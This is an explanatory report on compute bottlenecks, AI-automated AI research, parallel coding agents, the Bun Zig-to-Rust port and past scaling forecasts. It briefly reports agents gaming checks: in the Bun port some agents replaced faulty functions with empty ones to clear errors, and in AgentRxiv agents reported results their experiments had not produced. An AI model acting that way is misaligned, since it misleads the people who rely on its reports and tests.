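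Forethought guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. If so, limited compute would barely slow research until research labor had grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought also gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, once AI does the research, better algorithms alone will within a year have the same effect as 100,000 times more training compute.

### What do the laboratories' own choices show?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate ρ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over those years, while researchers' wages rose. If the labs responded by buying so much compute that wages became a smaller share of their spending, compute was a good substitute for researchers.

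In this test, Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is about 0.61. If that is right, adding compute could speed up research without limit, even with the same number of researchers. With equal weights on compute and researchers, ten times the compute would make research 4.6 times as fast.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive over the decade, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, a laboratory needs researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions, so compute for more large experiments would add nothing without more staff.

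The same data therefore support anything from no gain to a 4.6-fold gain. There are only 27 observations, some of them rough. The head counts include staff who do no research, and most of the wage figures for some companies come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI suggests a ratio closer to nine to one. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could badly distort the result if the true ratio changed over the decade.

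### Experiments that have to run in sequence

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and researchers can't study the finished model until training ends.

Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months, with eight for developing methods, one for a trial run and three for the final run. If ten times the staff and chips make development 5.6 times as fast, it takes 1.4 months. The whole cycle then takes 5.4 months, which is 2.2 times as fast. Because the two runs take four months, speeding up development alone could never make the cycle more than three times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The laboratory could use the extra chips to shorten the runs, but then it couldn't also train a larger model.

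Researchers need trial runs partly because some methods help large models much more than small ones. The transformer, for example, gives only small gains at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for initial training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to about 16-fold and 3.4-fold. A researcher who tests ideas only on small models may therefore reject one that would have worked well at full size. Some problems also appear only in larger runs, as may have happened with GPT-4.5.

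Researchers can avoid some of these delays. They can often predict a large model's performance from a series of small ones, and they can keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence on how much these methods can help. Laboratories may also have found methods that suit large models because those were the methods they looked for. If so, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might find different ones.

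A power law such as S^0.75 doesn't account for work that must be done in sequence, so it implies that ten million times as many researchers would make progress 178,000 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider an alternative in which the pace rises with the logarithm of research effort. In this version, extra researchers take the most easily divided tasks first, and eventually they can do little except wait for experiments.

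| Research effort | Pace with λ = 0.75 | Pace with the logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 times | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10 million times | 178,000 | 13 |

Both versions give the same benefit for a small increase from today's level of effort, but they already differ by a factor of two at ten times the effort, which is roughly where a crash program would start. Epoch AI similarly criticizes models that use past growth to predict how quickly AI could improve itself, because these models allow for ideas getting harder to find but not for a limit on how much research can go on in parallel.

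### What if better AI speeds up the research?

Extra compute would have a larger effect if the resulting models helped develop their successors. Tom Davidson published an early formal model of this feedback in 2023, and economists have since tried to work out how strong it must be to keep AI progress accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but it assumes ρ = 0, which rules out a hard limit from compute.

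Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each gain in AI capability must raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. If training compute stays the same, gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, so they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to effort. Each additional point must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive.

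They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is only 4.4 percent. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the feedback would already have reached the threshold. They think the feedback is getting stronger, and cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

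Feedback below the threshold still makes outside resources more effective. In this model, at 9 percent per point, a permanent 10 percent increase in staff and experimental compute would eventually make algorithms about 24 percent more efficient, compared with 10 percent without help from AI.

The calculation also leaves out AI's growing ability to choose which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares that ability with human experts' judgment and finds that better choices make the same experimental compute more productive, with the effect doubling every 4.6 points on the index. If AI directed experiments that accounted for half of all research spending, its better choices would add about 7.5 percent per point. Together with the 9 percent, that would just pass the threshold. This result depends on laboratories giving AI that much control over their experiments.

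Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI took over all of the research. Progress would speed up if λ/β were above 1 and fade if it were below 1. The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals for two of them extend below 1. Using the averages of λ and β, and assuming that nothing else holds research back, they calculate that AI would be improving ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

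That date depends on the doubtful λ of 1.40. We can estimate λ/β from past growth rates more reliably than either exponent alone, so a lower λ would also mean a lower β. With λ = 0.75 and the same ratio, progress would still accelerate, but would take about two and a half years to become ten times as fast.

Forecasts made before the latest models came out were cautious. In an August 2025 survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His prediction is a different one, because AI could do that without making progress much faster.

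Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, while other abilities continue to depend on scarce data. AI research could then speed up greatly while progress toward AGI speeds up less.

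### How many months would more compute save?

To turn a faster pace into an earlier date, we also have to account for the compute that laboratories would have acquired anyway. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, the same gain as in the CES function with equal weights and ρ = 0. In the model, better AI also makes research more productive.

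The period lasts 18 months if a laboratory uses half of its compute for research on new capabilities, and 22.1 months if it uses a quarter. With a fixed supply of chips, halving research compute would make any such project take 41 percent longer. The increase here is only 23 percent because the slower laboratory has better equipment by the time it reaches the later stages.

The same formula gives the effect of starting with more compute.

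| Compute, relative to the baseline | Duration (months) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | – |
| 2 | 14.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 56% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 84% |

These figures are illustrative. The 18-month baseline comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the effect of compute on the pace instead of estimating it. But growing compute would also matter with other baselines. Doubling compute would save 24 percent of the time with a nine-month baseline, 20 percent with 18 months, and 14 percent with 36 months, because ordinary growth would supply more of the compute over a longer period.

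Gan also calculates that the period could last 69 months if three competing laboratories all followed a common rule on how much research to do. By the model's formula, they would have to cut their research compute by a factor of about 800 to go that slowly. The last row of the table, in which a laboratory completes the whole period in 2.9 months, depends just as heavily on the formula. A single large training run can take longer than that today.

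## Do large numbers of AI agents shorten engineering work?

A manager can add a hundred AI agents to a project in minutes, give them all the same instructions and notes, and dismiss them an hour later. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and create extra communication. Agents may avoid most of the training, but they still have to divide the work and fit the pieces together, and somebody has to check the result.

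### One agent or many?

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared one agent working alone in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a main agent that could hand parts of the job to as many as 20 subagents. In both setups, the agents had to write complete programs for 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. For NL2Repo, they write a Python library that matches a written description. For ProgramBench, they also get a working copy of the program to rebuild, without its source code. Hidden tests measure how much of the new program works.

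| | NL2Repo, one agent | NL2Repo, with subagents | ProgramBench, one agent | ProgramBench, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Average time (minutes) | 26.6 | 19.3 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Average cost | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |

On NL2Repo, the subagents cut the average time by 27 percent and multiplied the cost by 3.8. By the COCOMO II estimate, cutting the time by 25 percent takes human programmers 1.43 times the effort. The agents' time saving was therefore proportionally much more expensive, although it cost less than nine dollars. On ProgramBench, the subagents saved no time. With two newer models, they made runs on that benchmark 33 percent longer for one and 14 percent shorter for the other.

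The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because only ProgramBench's tests require the modules to work together. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules written in parallel can pass early. After five minutes, programs written with subagents passed 47 percent of the tests, and those written by a single agent passed 17 percent. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, which can't work until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. A main agent with subagents wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for an agent working alone.

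The gains in quality were also small. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the subagents added. On 16 hard tasks the subagents added more, 8.8 points. But when Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent a one-sentence instruction to examine the original program before starting, its score rose by 6.7 points. The instruction raised the cost by 50 percent, while subagents raised it by 275 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of extra workers on these tasks came from extra checking.

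Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a new agent takes over. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, they either let it continue or gave its code to an agent with an empty conversation, which had to read the code first. The new agent made faster progress during the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were close in five of them. In the sixth, the original agent spent that hour checking one feature and made almost no further progress. Bringing a new agent up to speed therefore seems to take very little time, and replacing an experienced one can even help.

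Parallel agents did better than a single agent on some longer jobs. On a program that displays the differences between files, a group of agents scored clearly higher than one agent for the same money, and with one of the two models the group took less than half the time. But on a compiler the group scored lower. Lyu and colleagues ran only three tasks of this length, too few to show how often a group would do better.

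### Agents editing the same code

More agents don't necessarily finish sooner, even when they have separate tasks. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), raising the maximum number of agents from two to eight increased the average number working from 2.0 to 6.4. The cost of 16 programming projects rose from $199 to $429, but the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

One reason is that a manager can divide the work badly. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a project in which an AI manager assigned several of its eight workers to different functions in the same file. Their changes overlapped, and the extra activity didn't produce steady progress.

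*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) measured such collisions in an extreme case where every agent rewrote the same file. The number of conflicts was one less than the number of agents, so 32 agents produced 31 conflicts, far fewer than the 496 pairs in Brooks's worst case. A planner that scheduled the edits in advance prevented all the conflicts, while a tool that only warned agents about collisions prevented none because its warnings came too late. However, if agents have to take turns on a file, that part of the work is sequential again.

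Agents can also waste time by repeating each other's work. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested giving a group of agents a shared record of who was doing what. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78 percent to zero, and useful output more than tripled. Sarkar was testing his own tool, but *AgentRoom* (2026) also found that parallel agents with no coordination did worse than one agent. Software can evidently save much of the time lost to poor coordination, but somebody has to set it up.

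### Parallel research

A research project may need only one good result, so a failed attempt doesn't have to fit with anyone else's work. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested whether several AI "laboratories" could make faster progress by sharing their papers. Each laboratory was a group of agents that planned experiments, ran them and wrote up the results. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt a small OpenAI model to solve MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems. Without their help, the model solved 70.2 percent of the problems.

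One laboratory needed 23 papers to reach 76.2 percent, while three working in parallel needed seven. If that means seven each, the three wrote 21 in total. At the average speed, they would have taken about 10 hours instead of 29. Tripling the number of laboratories would then have cut the time to about a third with no extra work.

The advantage was smaller by the end. After 40 papers from each laboratory, the three laboratories had spent $279.60 and reached 79.8 percent, while the single laboratory had spent $92.00 and reached 78.2 percent. On a test of 500 problems, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 1.6 points. The three laboratories also had 120 attempts at a lucky score, while the single laboratory had 40. They sometimes duplicated each other's experiments, although they could read each other's finished papers.

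Schmidgall and Moor had to check the programs and their output by hand before accepting a score, because the agents sometimes reported results that their experiments hadn't produced. Three laboratories produce three times as many results to check, and the reported running times don't include the time spent checking.

### Where companies lose the gain

A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to a program, usually after someone else has reviewed the changes. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

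Part of this increase came from changes that affected the whole company. After excluding that part, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Two other methods, which averaged over the whole period since each developer adopted AI, gave increases of only 14 and 18 percent. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less. The gain was about 12 percent in older code and 44 percent in projects started since 2022.

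Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

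Even so, changes written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review to approval. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality hadn't obviously suffered. But that measure doesn't count faults nobody has noticed yet, and reviewers who write fewer comments may catch fewer faults.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed software development from the first lines of code to software that users can download. It compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

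| Activity | With all the AI tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Part of the decline down the table may be only because AI writes longer programs. A release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. But Demirer and colleagues found that although app stores were receiving more new apps, people weren't using new apps more than before.

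Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which makes the two very poor substitutes. This corresponds to ρ = −3 in the CES function from the previous section. With equal weights, even unlimited AI output would raise the final result by only 26 percent if people did no more work than before. The real process has several such stages, so the 26 percent is only an illustration. The limit would rise if AI could also take over the later stages.

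### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody can test this estimate, and Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used. But even if the engineers would have needed only four months, the agents were still about 11 times as fast.

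The number of agents clearly mattered. Up to 64 worked at once, in four groups of 16. If an average of ten were running at a time, one agent working at the same rate would have needed about 110 days.

The port was unusually easy to divide because Bun already existed. The old code defined almost everything the new code should do, and agents could translate its 1,448 files separately. The Rust compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents could also divide by file. Bun's test suite, with more than a million checks, was written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions.

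The agents still had trouble coordinating. Within minutes of starting, they were running version-control commands that interfered with each other's work. Giving every agent its own copy of the code would have filled the machine's disk, so Sumner made four copies and banned the commands. Later, some agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Two other agents reviewed each change, and Sumner told them to reject code that needed a long comment to justify it.

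According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two of the port's roughly eleven days. Most of the remaining time went on fixing errors and failed tests and cleaning up the code. Even if the translation had taken no time, the port would still have taken about nine days, though more agents could have shortened some of that remaining work.

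The Rust version of Bun works well enough for wide use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found Rust files from Bun in his own copy. Sumner's team has found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. Sumner says he would never have attempted the port without the agents, because a year without improvements to Bun would have been unacceptable. In that sense the agents made a new project possible instead of speeding up one already planned.

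### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a reason why a job like the port of Bun divides so much better than most. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the agent can't predict what the person in charge wants, so the person has to specify it. People also have to check the work, correct errors and divide up the task. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, then

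human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing.

Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions, ν is 0.1, and the other sources of human effort add up to 0.05 per decision. The task takes 150 units of human effort, and one twice as large takes 300. With a better agent that halves ν, the two tasks take 100 and 200 units, so doubling the task still doubles the effort. Human effort is like the serial fraction in Amdahl's law, because adding agents doesn't reduce it.

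Several people can share this effort. Liang calculates that with the best team size, a task four times as large would take about twice as long and require four times as much total human effort.

Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. His simulations use the same assumptions, so they can't confirm it. The conclusion could fail if one decision by a person settled many smaller ones, or if automatic tests replaced human checking. Liang thinks it is most likely to fail if agents learn what people want during a task and need less and less guidance.

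The formula also allows large savings. In the port of Bun, ν was close to zero and tests did most of the checking. One engineer spent 11 days on work estimated to take 750 working days, so human effort fell to about 1.5 percent of the estimate. At that rate, it matters little that human effort grows in proportion to the task.

Liang expects much smaller savings in frontier research, where agents can't predict what researchers want and nobody can check the results automatically. AI research only partly fits this description, because researchers can automatically score a new method on a test like MATH-500. But the score doesn't show whether the method is a step toward AGI.

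### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. It did not report a sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

If the 26 percent is a share of working time, and the other 74 percent goes no faster than before, the work as a whole is at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), even if the part Claude leads now takes no time. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because the 26 percent may include experiments that nobody would have run without Claude.

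## How have claims that more compute would soon bring general intelligence held up?

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Andy Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that Google, Facebook and similar companies would start projects 100 times as large as GPT-3, "with timelines measured in months". Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could build a transformative AI system but haven't, because nobody has realized it is possible. His prediction is easier to check than most because he gave a size and a rough date.

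### The 2020 overhang claim

Jones started with budgets. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so they could easily have spent $1 billion on a model 100 times as large. Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for driverless cars, which Jones thought would take much longer to reach the market.

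Jones also thought the computing could cost much less. The $5 million estimate assumed chips that cost $10,000 each and performed 30 trillion operations per second. Spread over a year of use, that comes to about $1,000 per petaFLOP/s-day (a quadrillion operations per second for one day). Nvidia sold a $1,000 graphics card that could perform 125 trillion operations per second of the kind AI needs, which would lower the price to about $25. He doubted that anyone could achieve this in practice and treated it as a lower bound.

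Jones considered other obstacles, including a shortage of training text and the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of chips. Chip supply was the hardest to reconcile with his dates. He estimated that GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. Without more efficient chips, a project 100 times as large would have needed chips worth a whole quarter's sales, and he expected several companies to want a project that size. He admitted that Nvidia would struggle to raise production within months.

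Nine months later nobody had announced a model close to that size, and Jones called his own post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times as large within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety after GPT-3, and had assumed others would react similarly. He still believed that companies could afford far larger models, but persuading them to pay was "apparently much harder than I thought".

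### When did a model reach 100 times GPT-3's compute?

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of most of the largest models since GPT-3.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.8 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 68 |
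| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,100 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra was therefore the first model above 100 times GPT-3's compute, almost three and a half years after Jones's post. The date is a little uncertain because Epoch AI describes its estimates for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as low-precision. If GPT-4 used 50 percent more compute than the table shows, OpenAI passed the mark nine months earlier.

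That is about when the existing trend would have produced such a model. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. Jones had in effect predicted that companies would increase compute faster than the trend once they had seen GPT-3.

The companies could have paid for it. GPT-4's chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than the $1 billion Jones had in mind. The chip figure counts only the share of the chips' working life used for GPT-4. But most of the companies didn't yet believe that larger models were worth building. In a comment on Jones's post, Gwern argued that Google Brain was too focused on products, and that DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, from modules like those of the brain. OpenAI was betting that simple designs would keep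 improving as they grew.

Two years after GPT-3, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most researchers still had no interest in scaling and many were hostile to it. He also blamed the pandemic, which had distracted people, and a chip shortage that left many laboratories using five-year-old hardware. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed the large companies' minds. Gwern later called it a "Sputnik moment". Google's chief executive merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the new laboratory to build a competitor, and Gemini came out a year later.

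About 28 months of the wait passed before ChatGPT and 12 after it. A year is close to Jones's "months", although Google had been buying chips well before it changed its mind. But persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI needed no persuading and still took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Jones thought the key question was whether a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities. He considered this plausible, but if it didn't happen, he expected progress to slow to the pace at which chips improve. Grok 3 passed that level of compute in February 2025. It was not obviously better than people at most jobs, but progress did not slow to the pace of chips, and AI then improved faster than most forecasters expected.

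One reason is that companies found other ways to use compute. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four sources of progress. Besides training larger models on more text, companies used reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct results), gave models more computing time to work on each answer, and built software that lets models act as agents. Jones had considered only training larger models on more text.

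### Was fusion closer than AGI?

Another post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, made nearly the opposite claim, that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion power and probably much further away. According to the post, scientists fully understood the physics of fusion and agreed that the blueprint for a reactor would work, and an international project had tens of billions of dollars to build it. The post said that AGI had no agreed theory, that most experts thought existing designs would fail however large they became, and that the biggest AI projects cost only tens of millions of dollars, which critics often called too much.

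Some readers disputed the facts. One said there was no consensus that tokamaks would ever produce practical power. The author answered that about 99 percent of people who had studied fusion thought a tokamak could produce more energy than it consumed, which is a much weaker claim than that it could produce practical power. The same reader objected to comparing a whole reactor with a single AI model, and said ITER's construction budget should be compared with what all AI researchers spent on chips over a similar period.

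Others questioned whether known physics and a blueprint help much in predicting when a project will be finished. One cited Hitler's planned railway with tracks three meters apart, which needed no new technology but never opened, while people did land on the Moon and now carry smartphones. Another said experts had usually been too optimistic about fusion and too pessimistic about AI. The author disagreed about AI, because people have been predicting thinking machines since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century.

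In a further reply, a commenter said that uncontrolled fusion is easy, as bombs show, and that the hard part is controlling it, while AGI might not need such fine control to work. The commenter also saw an argument on the other side, because fusion happens naturally in every star but nobody has observed intelligence anywhere except on Earth.

The post's premise about money no longer holds. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, one AI company would spend tens of billions of dollars a year, about the total the post gave for the international reactor project. Experts also no longer agree that today's AI designs are a dead end, though many still think they are.

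There is still no accepted theory of intelligence, as the post said, but AI systems have improved without one. ITER had a blueprint and still fell behind schedule. The author gave it less than even odds of producing net energy by 2035, and the ITER Organization has since moved deuterium–tritium fusion to 2039. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant or a system that most people accept as AGI, so the post's conclusion could still be correct. But its reasons were mostly about how confident governments and investors were at the time, and their confidence in AI changed within a few years.

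### Scaling laws

Jones's argument assumed that models would keep improving as they grew. He had some evidence for this, because researchers had found that a language model's error falls in a regular way as its training compute increases. Error here means, roughly, how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. In its simplest form, the relationship is

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from experiments. Such a formula is called a scaling law. A fuller version adds a minimum error, because no model could predict every word that people write.

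If b is 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, ten times the compute reduces the error by 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase removes 11 percent of the remaining error, so a hundred times the compute reduces the original error by 21 percent, and a thousand times reduces it by 29 percent. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute (2^20).

Better chips account for part of the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the cost of training the largest models has grown 2.4-fold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year, each dollar bought about 1.7 times as much compute as the year before, and a hundredfold increase in compute cost about 18 times as much.

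The formula doesn't predict what a model with 21 percent less error will be able to do. A small reduction could come from learning more obscure facts or from learning to reason, and learning to reason would matter far more. So someone can accept the scaling laws and still doubt that larger models will lead to AGI.

It was also unclear in 2020 how far the law would hold. The analysis Jones cited predicted that it would break down at around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Grok 3 used about 400 times that amount, but laboratories revised the original formula along the way. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla led to new scaling laws, which implied that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Gwern concluded that PaLM would be the largest model of its type and that laboratories would use extra compute to train such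 models more fully.

### How much did AI improve as spending grew?

Epoch AI has scored GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The score of OpenAI's leading model thus rose 24 points in 29 months, then 16 in the next 13. Epoch AI occasionally revises the scores slightly, so these rates are approximate.

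METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, roughly a 200-fold increase in three years, or a doubling every four to five months.

Both measures may overstate how useful the models are. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Test developers also have to choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favors tidy problems. He cites data on AI use by staff at OpenAI and Google that show models succeeding only on much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success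 grew far more slowly than popular forecasts had implied.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

### How much of the improvement came from compute?

By a rough calculation, more compute and better algorithms contribute almost equally to AI progress. If each year training compute grows fourfold and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, the combined effect equals 12 times the compute. That is about 3.6 doublings a year, of which compute supplies two, or 56 percent. However, researchers also need compute for experiments, so algorithms would probably have improved more slowly if all spending on compute had stopped growing.

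Grok 4 suggests that adding compute may not make a model much better if the methods for using that compute don't keep up. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI gave Grok 4 more training data than any earlier model had, but people who assessed it didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other laboratories' improvements in algorithms.

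The most detailed evidence on recent progress comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation in which METR studied internal test results and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause this speedup. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

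Anthropic may still have needed to buy more chips to do this. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. Anthropic's total spending on compute is also rising about fourfold a year, and its researchers get help from AI models, which run on chips that don't count as training compute.

The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's unreleased models make a large difference. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR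 found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate for all the research staff, a company only 1.9 times as fast would be losing most of the benefit elsewhere, perhaps while people waited for experiments. But the employees probably overestimated the benefit, and the newest models arrived only in the last few months of the year METR measured.

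### How fast can a newcomer catch up?

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The roughly 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus data center, which opened the following year, cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the company must have spent billions on them. Grok 3 came out 23 months after xAI was founded. According to *Compute-intensive models*, xAI said Grok 3 used about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. Grok 4 came out five months after Grok 3 and roughly matched the leading models, though xAI seems to have used more compute than its competitors to reach that level.

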